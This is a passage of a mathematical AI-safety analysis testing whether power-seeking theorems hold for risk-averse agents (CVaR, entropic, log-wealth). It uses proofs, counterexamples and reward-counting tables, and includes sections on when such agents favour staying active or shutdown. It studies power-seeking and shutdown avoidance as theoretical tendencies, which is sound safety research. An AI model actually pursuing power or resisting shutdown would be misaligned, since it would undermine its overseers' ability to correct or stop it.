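CVaR is further from the theorem because it is not an expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser that is indifferent between two gambles must also be indifferent between either gamble and a coin toss that decides which one it faces. CVaR at level 0.5, which averages the worst half of cases, gives a sure 50 a value of 50. It gives the same value to a gamble with a ¼ chance of 0 and a ¾ chance of 100, since the worst half contains equal shares of zeros and hundreds. If a fair coin decides between the two, the result is 0 with probability ⅛, 50 with probability ½ and 100 with probability ⅜. The worst half then consists of all the zeros and three quarters of the fifties, so CVaR values the coin toss at 37.5 instead of 50.

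### A proof for any law-invariant objective

One argument settles all of these cases. Suppose an agent at a starting state chooses between two branches, A and B. Let φ be a relabelling that swaps pairs of states, as before, and leaves the starting state fixed. Branch B contains a copy of A's trajectory distributions if, for every policy available in A, some policy available in B produces the relabelled trajectories with the same probabilities.

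The reward function φR gives each state's partner the reward that the state has under R. A run in A under R therefore yields the same rewards, in the same order, as its relabelled counterpart in B under φR. The two policies then have the same distribution of returns, so a law-invariant objective assigns them the same value.

Let V_A(R) be the best objective value that the agent can get in branch A under reward function R, and V_B(R) the best in branch B. Since B can match anything in A once the rewards have moved,

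V_B(φR) ≥ V_A(R) for every R.

This also holds with φR in place of R. Applying φ twice restores the original rewards, so

V_B(R) ≥ V_A(φR) for every R.

Now suppose that R strictly favours A, so that V_A(R) > V_B(R). Putting the three inequalities together gives

V_B(φR) ≥ V_A(R) > V_B(R) ≥ V_A(φR)

so φR strictly favours B. Different reward functions have different partners, so every member of an orbit that strictly favours A has its own counterpart that strictly favours B. At least half of the strict preferences in each orbit are for B.

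This is the same chain of inequalities as in Turner and Tadepalli's Lemma B.7, with objective values in place of probabilities. The substitution is valid because their definition of retargetability applies to any function that assigns a number to a set of options. The lemma's guaranteed ratio of at least n to one for n copies also holds, as long as each swap leaves the other copies in place.

Suppose a courtyard has one gate on the left and two on the right. Behind each gate are two rooms, and a fair coin decides which one the agent stays in permanently. Each of the six rooms gives a different reward per step, from 1 to 6, and the agent applies its objective to its long-run average reward. The right side contains two copies of the left gate, so in every orbit at least twice as many reward functions should favour the right as favour the left.

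The rewards can be assigned to the rooms in 720 ways. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.5 values each gate at the reward in its worse room. Each of the three gates is equally likely to have the highest such value, so 480 assignments favour the right and 240 favour the left. For an agent that maximises expected reward, 416 favour the right, 192 favour the left, and 112 are ties. For both agents, the assignments favouring the right outnumber those favouring the left by at least two to one, as guaranteed.

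The proof does not require the agent to dislike risk, or even to prefer more reward to less. The result therefore also holds for an agent that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is not a monotone objective. It holds for risk-seeking agents too. Ávila Pires and colleagues train an agent to maximise an "optimistic" CVaR, the average over the best cases instead of the worst. In one gridworld, the best achievable mean return is about 3. When the average covers the top tenth of cases or less, their agent takes gambles that reach the highest possible return, about 4.5, only about one time in eight. This agent chooses very differently from a cautious one, but the result still applies because its objective is also law-invariant.

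The return does not have to be a discounted sum either. The relabelled run collects the same rewards in the same order, so the proof works for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the reward sequence. This removes one limitation that *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* identifies in the earlier theorems, which assume a goal made up of separate rewards at each time step.

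The result can also cover agents that don't maximise. Lemma B.11 establishes a symmetry for expected utilities, and the same symmetry holds for every law-invariant value of a trajectory distribution. A rule that depends only on the number of options and their CVaRs therefore has the symmetry that the counting argument requires, whether it satisfices, quantilises or chooses with Boltzmann probabilities. As in Proposition A.11, the swaps must leave the full set of options unchanged.

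### What the proof requires

So far we have compared only two branches. If the agent also has a third, B might beat A in a rearranged deal while the third branch beats both. To conclude that B is optimal overall at least as often as A, we need the swap to leave the third branch's trajectory distributions unchanged. Proposition 6.9 has a similar condition on states the agent can reach through other actions.

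The copy must also exist for the policies that the agent uses. A CVaR maximiser's best plan can depend on its history, because the reward it has already collected may change how much risk it should take. This is not a problem if φ maps all of branch A, with its actions and transition probabilities, onto part of branch B, because every plan in A then has a counterpart in B that responds to the relabelled history in the same way. A match that holds only for policies with one fixed action per state may not be enough.

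Law-invariance excludes agents that are averse to power-seeking actions as such, a possibility that *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* raises. Such an agent cares which actions it takes as well as how much reward it collects. Moving the rewards therefore does not move its aversion, and the pairing of reward functions no longer works. The paper suggests that power-seeking choices might still be more common on balance if an observer has no reason to expect aversion more than attraction. This argument restores the symmetry by averaging over agents, so it gives no guarantee about an agent that designers have deliberately made averse.

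It also matters that φ undoes itself. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* allows any permutation when it compares positions by relabelled copies, and this turns out to be too permissive. Consider two lotteries over the same three outcomes:

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Each lottery can be turned into the other, but only by rotating all three outcomes. The paper's Proposition 3 implies that an agent with random goals is equally likely to choose either lottery. But suppose the agent values one outcome, picked uniformly at random, at 1 and the other two at 0. It prefers the first lottery if it values outcome 1 and the second if it values outcome 2 or 3, so it chooses the second with probability 2/3.

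This example violates the paper's requirement that every region of possible utility functions have some probability, but spreading a tiny amount of probability over the remaining utility functions satisfies the requirement and keeps the answer close to 2/3. The stronger result for copies that lie in the interior of the larger set (Proposition 4) has the same problem. If a position offers all the lotteries in a small region around the first one, its set of options contains a copy of the second lottery in its interior, yet the agent still prefers the second lottery about two thirds of the time.

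Both results hold if the permutations are restricted to those that are their own inverses. Proposition 3 then also extends to risk-averse agents, because its proof relies only on the symmetry of the goals and the fact that adding lotteries cannot lower the best available value.

### When visit distributions match but the risks differ

As the repeated coin toss showed, policies with identical visit distributions can differ in CVaR, which is enough to make the counting argument fail. Suppose one action tosses a fair coin and puts the agent permanently in room x or room y, while another sends it back and forth between rooms x′ and y′ forever. In the long run, the agent's expected share of time is one half in each of x and y under the toss, and one half in each of x′ and y′ under alternation. Swapping x with x′ and y with y′ turns either recurrent state distribution into the other.

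If these are the agent's only two options, Theorem 6.13 applies in both directions, so under expected average reward each orbit must split evenly between them. Of the 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, 8 favor the toss, 8 favor alternation and 8 produce a tie.

For CVaR at level 0.5, the toss is worth the smaller of its two rewards, while alternation is worth the average of its two. Alternation is now better in 16 of the 24 deals, the toss is better in 4, and they tie in 4. The toss still has a copy of alternation's visit distribution, yet it is better in fewer deals, so Theorem 6.13 as written is false for CVaR.

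The same imbalance appears if the four rewards are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Let v be the average of the rewards at x′ and y′. The toss is better only if both of its rewards exceed v, which has probability (1 − v)². The average of two uniform draws has mean ½ and variance 1/24, so the expected value of (1 − v)² is ¼ + 1/24 = 7/24. The CVaR agent therefore prefers alternation with probability 17/24, about 71%, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral agent.

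The split is also uneven under the entropic objective with β = 1, where 16 deals favor alternation and 8 favor the toss. Under log-wealth, the split stays even at 12 to 12 if the four numbers are growth factors, because each option's expected growth rate is then the average of two logarithms.

Objectives applied to a total or average reward don't require full trajectory distributions. For example, the order in which a run visits states doesn't affect its long-run average reward, so it is enough to copy the probability of each possible division of the run's time among states. For a discounted return, it is enough to copy the probability of each possible list of discounted visit totals, with one total per state. A visit distribution keeps only the mean of these totals.

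### Less dispersed copies

The proof requires only the inequality V_B(φR) ≥ V_A(R), so B's version of each option can be better than A's instead of matching it exactly. For a risk-averse agent, one way an option can be better is by having less dispersed outcomes.

Suppose that for every option in A, branch B contains an option whose relabelled time shares have the same mean but vary less between runs. Specifically, adding noise to these relabelled time shares gives the same distribution as the time shares of A's option, and the noise averages to zero whatever B's time shares are. A run's average reward is the average of the rewards, weighted by its time shares. So for every reward function R, the average reward in A has the same distribution as the average reward in B under φR, plus noise with a mean of zero.

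None of the three objectives gains from such noise. The entropic objective and log-wealth are expectations of concave functions, which flatten out as the payoff rises, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. For CVaR, one can write

CVaR_α(X) = max over c of { c − E[max(c − X, 0)]/α }

For each fixed c, the expression in braces is the expectation of a concave function of X. Noise cannot raise this expectation for any c, so it cannot raise the maximum.

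The inequality therefore holds for every R, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. In the last example, alternation is a less dispersed copy of the toss, because spending half the time in each room is the mean of the toss's two possible results. Under any of the three objectives, every orbit must then have at least as many strict preferences for alternation as for the toss. Lemma B.7 also covers this case, since its conditions are inequalities too, and the n-to-one guarantee still holds if B has n such copies.

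If B's copies are more dispersed, the inequality can fail, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The table below shows how much this matters in the courtyard. In the first column, there is a coin toss behind all three gates, as before. In the second, the agent alternates between the two rooms behind whichever right gate it chooses, while the left gate still has a coin toss. In the third, the agent alternates behind the left gate, and the right gates have coin tosses. Each entry lists the number of deals that favour the right side, tie, and favour the left.

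| Objective | All gates toss | Right gates alternate | Left gate alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average reward | 416, 112, 192 | 416, 112, 192 | 416, 112, 192 |
| Log-wealth, rewards as growth factors | 464, 32, 224 | 464, 32, 224 | 464, 32, 224 |
| Entropic, coefficient 1 | 480, 0, 240 | 544, 0, 176 | 400, 0, 320 |
| CVaR, level 0.5 | 480, 0, 240 | 576, 48, 96 | 272, 96, 352 |

The first two rows don't change, because the expected time shares are the same in every column. When the right gates alternate, the CVaR agent favours the right by six to one, well above the guaranteed two to one. When only the left gate alternates, the CVaR agent favours the left in most deals that aren't ties, even though the right has twice as many gates. The entropic agent still favours the right there, but only by five to four.

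The reversal happens because the better of two gambles is often worth less to the agent than one steady average. The agent doesn't value choice any less, and it still picks the better of the two right gates in every deal. But a second gate only gives it another gamble to choose from, without letting it control which room it ends up in.

The less-dispersed result relaxes only part of the condition. For a CVaR or entropic agent, the relabelled copies must be no riskier than the original options, and their means must still match exactly. Exact matches are hard to find once chance is involved.

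## Does a risk-averse agent that revises its plans still value more options?

A risk-averse agent that revises its plans does not necessarily value more options. An agent that maximises CVaR can revise its plan partway through. If it expects to do so, an extra option can make a branch less attractive, and the guarantee that most reward functions favour the branch with more options can fail. The guarantee still holds if the agent sticks to its original plan or applies CVaR separately at each step. Entropic-risk agents don't have this problem as long as they don't discount future rewards.

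### Why the best plan depends on past rewards

Suppose an agent first receives either 0, with probability 0.4, or 4, with probability 0.6. Either way it then arrives at the same state, where it can take a sure 2 or toss a fair coin for 5 or 0. There is no discounting. The agent has four possible plans, with these values for CVaR at level 0.5:

| Choice after receiving 0 | Choice after receiving 4 | CVaR |
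|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Sure 2 | 3.2 |
| Sure 2 | Sure 2 | 2.8 |
| Coin toss | Coin toss | 2.4 |
| Sure 2 | Coin toss | 2.4 |

The best plan is to gamble after bad luck and play safe after good luck. A policy that looks only at the current state can't do this. Randomising doesn't help either, because a random mixture of plans never has a higher CVaR than the best plan in it. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) distinguishes static risk measures, which apply to the total return, from dynamic ones, which apply recursively. Only static measures may require a policy that depends on history.

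The formula for CVaR as a maximum over c explains the pattern. Once the agent has found the best c, which is 6 here, it only has to minimise its average shortfall below that target. After receiving 4, the agent needs 2 more, and the sure 2 provides exactly that. After receiving 0, it will miss the target either way, by 3.5 on average with the coin toss and by 4 with the sure 2.

The agent therefore needs to remember only how much reward it has collected. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this running total the agent's stock, and credit Bäuerle and Ott with introducing it in 2011 to maximise CVaR. With discounting, they add each new reward to the stock and divide the result by γ, which keeps the stock on the same scale as future rewards. A policy that depends only on the current state and the stock can then be optimal. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a similar method that solves the planning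 problem for each target and then picks the best target. They show that value iteration, the standard method of repeatedly updating estimated values, still works on the enlarged set of states.

The original power-seeking theorems don't apply directly to this enlarged MDP because each reward changes the stock, so rearranging the rewards also changes the transitions between enlarged states. The general proof for law-invariant objectives avoids this problem because a relabelled run has the same stock as the original at every step.

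### A planning shortcut that overstates CVaR

The stock can take any value, so planning takes a lot of computation. A popular alternative, which Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, tracks a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. The worst half of all runs might include every run through one state and only a few of the runs through another, so the algorithm applies CVaR at a different risk level in each state.

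This works for calculating the CVaR of a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* shows that it can fail when the algorithm also has to choose the policy. In the counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. It receives 10 in one state, and in the other it can take 0 or accept a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 otherwise. At level 0.5, the CVaR is 0 if it takes the 0 and −14 if it accepts the gamble. The best value is therefore 0, but the algorithm returns 4, however finely it divides the risk levels.

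The algorithm does two steps in the wrong order. To compute CVaR correctly, you fix a policy and then find the worst half of its outcomes, but the algorithm first divides the worst half between the states and then lets the agent choose its best response to that division. The paper lists several published algorithms with this error, including the one by Rigter and colleagues, as well as an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that track the reward collected so far don't have this error.

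*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) proves that the value the algorithm assigns to a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look better than it is. The paper also shows that a better algorithm can't fully repair the approach. In one MDP, agents with initial risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a tracked risk level of 0.5, but each should take a different action there, so no single policy based on the state and the tracked level can be right for all three. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

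An experiment that used the faulty algorithm to test whether CVaR agents seek power could measure the algorithm's errors instead, because its estimates aren't the CVaR that the agent will get. The counting argument still applies to those estimates as long as one branch contains a full copy of the other, including its actions and transition probabilities, because relabelling doesn't change the estimates and adding an action can't lower them.

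### An option the agent would rather not have

Remembering past rewards is not enough if the agent recalculates CVaR from scratch along the way. Suppose an agent that maximizes CVaR at level 0.5 has a 0.4 chance of getting 0. Otherwise, it chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and 6 with probability 0.8.

At the start, the worst half of cases consists of the 0.4 chance of getting nothing and another 0.1 from the runs that reach the choice. If the agent plans to take the sure 4, its CVaR is (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 4)/0.5 = 0.8. If it plans to gamble, the extra 0.1 comes entirely from the runs that pay 3 and its CVaR is 0.6, so it plans to take the 4.

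If the agent reaches the choice and calculates CVaR again, the sure 4 is worth 4 and the gamble is worth (0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 6)/0.5 = 4.8, so the agent now prefers to gamble. This kind of reversal is called time inconsistency. It happens because the agent originally counted only the worst sixth of the runs through the choice (0.1 out of 0.6), whereas it now counts the worst half. Its risk level is still 0.5, and it has learned nothing surprising.

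An agent that foresees this knows it will end up with the gamble, so it values the situation at 0.6, compared with 0.8 if the gamble were unavailable. It would give up as much as 0.2 in value beforehand to have the gamble removed.

With the same numbers, an agent can refuse free information. Suppose it has to choose between the sure 4 and the gamble before it learns whether it will get 0 anyway. It chooses the 4, and its CVaR is 0.8. It should decline an offer to find out first, because good news would lead it to gamble and lower its CVaR to 0.6. Peter Wakker, in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988), connected such aversion to violations of the independence condition in expected utility theory. Under that condition, mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third outcome should not change which one an agent prefers. Here, mixing in a 0.4 chance of 0 changes the agent's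 preference.

The proof that most reward functions favour the branch with more options assumes that if branch B can match everything in branch A, then B is worth at least as much as A. That is true of the best plan in each branch, but an agent that revises its plans may not follow the best plan, so this step of the proof fails for such an agent.

### Three ways to deal with a change of mind

**An agent that commits** makes its plan at the start and follows it. It can ignore any option it doesn't want, so extra options never hurt it. It can keep to the plan on its own by tracking its original target along with its stock. In the example the target is 4. When the agent reaches the choice, the sure 4 meets the target exactly and the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.2, so the agent still takes the 4.

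Mark Machina defended refusing to start afresh in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), on the grounds that risks an agent has already borne can still matter to what it wants. In his example, a mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. After the coin has landed, she has no reason to toss it again.

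**An agent that foresees its changes of mind** works backwards, predicting what it will choose at each later point and then picking the best first move given those predictions. This is the agent that would pay to remove the gamble.

**An agent with nested CVaR** applies CVaR at each step to the values it has calculated for the next step. At the choice, it values the gamble at 4.8. At the start, it treats the situation as a 0.4 chance of 0 and a 0.6 chance of 4.8, which is worth 0.96. It intends to gamble from the start, and it does. *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains that, under mild conditions, risk measures applied step by step have an optimal policy that doesn't depend on past rewards.

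| Agent | Value without the gamble | Value with the gamble | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.8 | 0.8 | Sure 4 |
| Foresees | 0.8 | 0.6 | Gamble |
| Nested CVaR | 0.8 | 0.96 | Gamble |

The nested agent is consistent, but its nested CVaR of 0.96 differs from the CVaR of its actual return, which is 0.6, the same as for the agent that foresees. Su and colleagues add that nested CVaR can be unbounded for total rewards even when every run eventually ends.

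### The majority can reverse

One unwanted option doesn't show that the power-seeking result fails, since extra options might still help under most reward functions. In the following example, which appears to be new, extra options hurt under most reward functions.

An agent chooses between a poor branch and a rich branch. Each has a 1/5 chance of dropping it into the same pit. Otherwise, the poor branch leads to a cabin, and the rich branch leads to a junction where the agent chooses between a second cabin and a lottery over four equally likely rooms. Once the agent reaches the pit, a cabin or a room, it stays there forever. The agent applies CVaR at level 0.8 to its long-run average reward. Swapping the two cabins turns the poor branch into part of the rich one, so the rich branch contains a copy of the poor branch as well as the lottery.

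There are nine states, including the start and the junction. Let one have a reward of 10, one a reward of 0 and the other seven a reward of 1. The orbit then has 9 × 8 = 72 reward functions.

| Agent | Favour the rich branch | Tie | Favour the poor branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward | 43 | 21 | 8 |
| Commits to its CVaR plan | 15 | 49 | 8 |
| Foresees its changes of mind | 15 | 37 | 20 |
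| Nested CVaR | 43 | 21 | 8 |

The agent that foresees its changes of mind favours the poor branch more often than the rich one. This is because of the 12 reward functions that put both the 10 and the 0 in lottery rooms. At the junction, the lottery is worth 1.25 and the second cabin 1, so the agent enters the lottery. From the start, however, the rich branch leads to five equally likely rewards: 10, 0, 1, 1 and 1. CVaR at level 0.8 leaves out the best and averages the rest, which gives 0.75. The poor branch guarantees 1, so the agent chooses it. An agent that could commit to the second cabin would be indifferent between the branches.

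Whether the guarantee holds for this agent depends on when it chooses. Suppose it can enter an exact copy of the poor branch before any chance event, and the extra options are no longer available once it is inside. Its later choices will then be the same as in the poor branch, so the rich branch is worth at least as much as the poor one and the guarantee holds again. The two gates on the right of the courtyard meet this condition because the agent picks a gate before any coin toss. The guarantee can fail when options stay open until after some of the uncertainty has been resolved, even though this is normally what makes open options useful.

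An agent might also revise its plans without expecting to. At the start it believes it will follow the best plan, so it chooses between the branches as the committed agent does, and the guarantee covers that first choice. When it later revises the plan, it may get a worse result than it expected.

The guarantee holds for nested CVaR under the condition from the previous section, that the rich branch contains a copy of the poor branch's trajectory distributions. If policies don't randomise, a trajectory distribution determines the probability of every next state after every history, and the calculation needs only these probabilities and the rewards. Adding options can't lower the value at any step, and raising the value at one step can't lower it at an earlier one. Matching only the distribution of the total return would not be enough, because nested CVaR isn't law-invariant and also depends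 on when the agent learns what has happened.

### Entropic risk and log-wealth

Not all risk-averse agents change their minds. Su and colleagues point out that, apart from the plain mean, the entropic risk measure is the only law-invariant risk measure with the tower property. With this property, an agent can value its prospects at each later state, then use those values to calculate a value at the start, and get the same answer as if it had valued the whole return at once. Reward it has already collected only adds a constant. In the example with the unwanted gamble, an entropic agent with β = 1 prefers the gamble both at the start (0.90 against 0.89) and at the choice (4.43 against 4).

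*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) states that under the entropic risk measure, some policy is optimal for the whole problem and for every later subproblem. This is not generally true of other risk measures. Su and colleagues prove that if there is no discounting and every run eventually ends, a single fixed policy is enough whenever the optimal value is finite, even with a mix of positive and negative rewards. An agent using the entropic risk measure therefore has no reason to change its plan later, and extra options can't make it worse off.

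A log-wealth agent is also consistent if it keeps track of its current wealth. It maximises the expected log of its final wealth, and the plan that is best at the start is still best after each possible outcome along the way.

With discounting, the best plan for an agent with an entropic objective can change over time, because discounting shrinks the stakes of later gambles and the agent is less cautious when stakes are small. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, give the example of a repeated lottery with a prize of 7. Before each draw, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, enter free with a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have only a 20% chance. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the best plan is to take the payment in the first four lotteries and pay for the 80% chance after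 that. This plan is worth 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best fixed policy. Bäuerle and colleagues also prove that in any finite MDP, some optimal plan settles into a fixed policy after enough steps.

To follow such a plan, the agent has to keep track of how much time has passed. If it recalculates before every lottery as though it were the first, it will take the payment every time, which is worth only 15.6 when judged from the start. An agent that foresees this would rather have the 80% chance as its only option, since that would be worth 21.4. So discounted entropic agents can also prefer not to have some options.

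Applying the entropic measure step by step solves this problem, as nested CVaR does for CVaR. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this approach guarantees an optimal fixed policy even with discounting. It may also make the agent more cautious. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example with a discount factor of ½ in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a safer gamble and a riskier one with a higher mean. An agent that applies the entropic measure to the whole return takes the safer gamble once and the riskier one from then on, while an agent that applies it step by step takes the safer gamble every time.

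## Does risk aversion make option-rich states more attractive or less?

Risk aversion makes an option-rich state more attractive if the agent can choose its outcome there and the alternative is a gamble. It makes the state less attractive if every option there is a gamble and the alternative has a certain outcome. In the second case, risk aversion can shift the majority of reward functions from favoring staying active to favoring shutdown.

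This happens because switching from expected reward to a risk-averse objective (CVaR, the entropic objective or the certainty equivalent of log-wealth) can only lower the value of a branch with random returns and doesn't change the value of a branch with certain returns. The certain branch therefore stays better under every reward function where it was already better, and may become better under others. A lower CVaR level or a higher entropic coefficient strengthens the effect.

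No such rule applies when both branches contain chance. For example, if every gate in the courtyard has a coin toss behind it, the three gates are alike, so each is equally likely to be the best when rewards are random and independent. The best gate is therefore one of the two on the right with probability 2/3, whether gates are ranked by expected reward or by CVaR.

The new calculations below measure the size of the effect. Each final state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent knows these rewards and applies its objective to its long-run average reward. The cautious agent maximises CVaR at level 0.5, so it values an even coin toss at its worse outcome.

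### A free choice against a coin toss

Suppose one branch lets the agent choose one of two rooms and stay there. On the other branch, a fair coin toss puts the agent permanently in one of two other rooms.

The free choice is worth the better of its two rewards, and both rewards fall below a number t with probability t². Under expected reward, the toss is worth the average T of its own two rewards, so the toss beats the free choice with probability equal to the expected value of T², which is 7/24 by the same calculation as for the toss against alternation. The free choice therefore wins in 17/24 of draws, about 71%.

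Under CVaR, the agent prefers the toss only if the two highest of the four rewards are both behind it, because the toss's worse room must have a higher reward than the better room of the free choice. This has probability 1/6, so the agent prefers the free choice in 5/6 of draws, about 83%.

In every orbit, a majority already favors the option-rich state, and risk aversion makes that majority larger here. Choosing the better of two rooms is never worse than choosing between them by coin toss, so the inequality used in the general proof holds under all three objectives.

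### A certain shutdown against risky options

In the next example, the option-rich choice is the one that involves chance. The agent can shut down permanently or enter a yard with k gates. Behind each gate, a fair coin flip determines which of two rooms the agent stays in permanently, and no two gates share a room.

Shutdown's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so it falls below any value v in that range with probability v. Staying active therefore wins with a probability equal to the average value of the best gate. If F(t) is the probability that a single gate is worth at most t, the best of k gates is worth at most t with probability F(t)ᵏ, and

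P(staying active wins) = 1 − ∫₀¹ F(t)ᵏ dt

Under expected reward, a gate is worth the average of its two rooms, so F(t) is 2t² for t up to ½ and 1 − 2(1 − t)² above that. With two gates, the integral is 1/40 over the lower half of the range and 1/3 + 1/40 over the upper half, for a total of 23/60. Staying active therefore wins in 37/60 of draws.

Under CVaR, a gate is worth more than t only if both of its rooms are, which has probability (1 − t)². Writing u for 1 − t, the integral becomes

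∫₀¹ (1 − u²)ᵏ du = 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 × … × 2k/(2k + 1)

For two gates this is 8/15, so staying active wins in only 7/15 of draws. That share rises to 19/35 with three gates and 187/315 with four. The table's second column shows the case where a single certain room replaces each coin toss, which makes the two agents behave identically.

| Gates | Certain rooms, either agent | Coin tosses, expected reward | Coin tosses, CVaR |
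|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 61.7% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 67.5% | 54.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 71.2% | 59.4% |

With two gates, chance lowers the active branch's share by 5 percentage points even when the agent is risk-neutral. Risk aversion lowers it by another 15 points, which is enough to reverse the majority.

The ranking by POWER also reverses. For an agent that cares about long-run average reward, the yard's POWER is the average value of its best gate, 37/60, compared with ½ for shutdown. If CVaR replaces expected return in the definition, the yard's POWER falls to 7/15, below that of shutdown.

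### From random draws to orbits

A share below one half shows that some orbits favour shutdown. One can draw the rewards in two steps, first picking five numbers and then dealing them to the five final states in random order. All the deals of the same five numbers belong to one orbit, so the overall share is an average of the shares within orbits. If at least half of every orbit favoured staying active, that average could not be 7/15. (Ties don't affect the argument, because continuous draws produce them with probability zero.)

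Turner and colleagues provide an equivalent test. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. Any claim that holds for most distributions in every orbit must therefore hold for this one.

Under CVaR at level 0.5, the result is stronger. Only the ranking of the rewards matters, so every orbit with distinct rewards splits in the same way. Take rewards of 1 to 5, which have 120 possible deals:

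- If shutdown gets the 1 or the 2, staying active always wins, because at least one gate has two better rooms. This accounts for 48 deals.
- If shutdown gets the 3, staying active wins only when the 4 and the 5 are behind the same gate. This happens in 8 of the 24 deals.
- If shutdown gets the 4 or the 5, staying active never wins.

The cautious agent therefore favours staying active in 56 deals and shutdown in 64. An agent that maximises expected reward favours staying active in 64 deals and shutdown in 40, and is indifferent in 16.

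The other two objectives can favour either staying active or shutdown. If the five numbers are growth factors, a log-wealth agent favours staying active by 64 to 56. An entropic agent favours staying active by the same margin if β is below about 0.48, and shutdown by that margin if β is higher. The threshold is the β at which the agent values a coin toss between 2 and 5 at exactly 3. So mild risk aversion narrows the majority for staying active in this example, and stronger risk aversion reverses it.

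The risk-neutral majority of 37/60 for staying active is an average over orbits, and a share above one half does not guarantee that every orbit favours staying active. With rewards of 0, 1, 7, 9 and 10, even the risk-neutral agent favours shutdown, by 64 permutations to 56. When shutdown gets the 9, for instance, the best possible gate combines the 10 with the 7 and is worth only 8.5.

### How many risky options restore a majority

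With coin tosses, the cautious agent needs three gates before a majority of draws favour staying active, and the risk-neutral agent needs two. The number depends on how cautious the agent is, and two gates are enough when its CVaR level is above about 0.57.

More possible outcomes behind each gate make a majority much harder to reach. Suppose each gate leads to one of n equally likely rooms, and the agent maximises CVaR at level 1/n, so that it judges each gate by its worst room. The exponent 2 in the last integral becomes n, and the integral is then

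n/(n + 1) × 2n/(2n + 1) × … × kn/(kn + 1)

Staying active has a majority once this product falls below ½.

| Rooms behind each gate | Gates needed for a majority |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 21 |

The number of gates the agent needs nearly doubles with each extra room, because more rooms lower the worst outcome behind a gate and make it harder to find a gate whose worst room is still good. A risk-neutral agent needs only two gates, however many rooms each has. Every gate's value averages ½ over the draws, and the better of two gates averages more than that.

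### Gallow's two leanings

Part of the disadvantage of risky options would remain without risk aversion, as the second row of the first table showed. This part of the disadvantage comes from a tendency Gallow found in expected-utility maximisers with random desires, who lean towards acts that leave less to chance. By random he means that every outcome has the same expected desirability, values above and below that mean are equally likely, and learning how much the agent wants one outcome reveals nothing about how much it wants the others. Uniform draws satisfy all three conditions.

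His even split between any two acts appears in the table as the 50% for a single gate. Reflecting every reward around the mean, so that r becomes 1 − r, also reflects the expected rewards and so reverses the agent's preference. Since the reflected rewards are as likely as the originals, the agent must prefer each act equally often.

CVaR breaks this symmetry. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 0.5 and the rooms behind the gate have rewards of 0.2 and 0.6. The cautious agent values the gate at 0.2 and prefers shutdown. Reflecting the rewards, so that each r becomes 1 − r, leaves shutdown at 0.5 and gives the rooms 0.8 and 0.4. The agent now values the gate at 0.4 and still prefers shutdown. This is why the agent prefers a single gate only a third of the time.

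Under expected reward, shutdown and a gate both have a mean value of ½ over the uniform draws, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for shutdown and 0.20 for the gate. Gallow's leaning against chance comes only from the gate's narrower spread. CVaR adds a further penalty by lowering the gate's mean value to ⅓.

The second leaning is towards acts that leave more choices for later. Gallow gives the example of an agent that is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If the agent commits to a plan, nearly all the available plans begin with waiting. If it instead works backwards from its later choices, it compares today's prize with the best of the future ones. With ten equally uncertain prizes, it takes the first only one time in ten. Both kinds of agent therefore lean towards waiting. This is compatible with the even split, because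 the agent can be equally likely to prefer either of any two plans even though most plans begin with waiting.

These two leanings conflict in the choice between shutdown and the yard. Shutdown leaves nothing to chance, so it scores 1 on Gallow's measure, against 0.71 for each gate. But only staying active gives the agent a further choice. If its desires follow a normal distribution, as in Gallow's result about chance, an expected-utility maximiser with two gates chooses shutdown with probability 36.6% and each gate with probability 31.7%. Shutdown is the most likely single plan, but the agent stays active 63.4% of the time, so the leaning towards later choices outweighs the other.

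The CVaR agent chooses shutdown more often than the two gates combined. It picks shutdown with probability 53.3% and each gate with probability 23.3%, whatever continuous distribution the rewards come from, because only their ranking matters. Gallow proves that an expected-utility maximiser chooses each of three acts with a probability of at least 25% when no two acts can lead to the same outcome. Each gate falls below that minimum here because the proof relies on the even split, which does not hold under CVaR.

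Gallow gives no general rule for which bias is stronger. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, he told a commenter that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in the decision the commenter had described. For shutdown against k gates, the answer follows from the formulas above and depends on both k and the agent's attitude to risk.

### Options that share a risk

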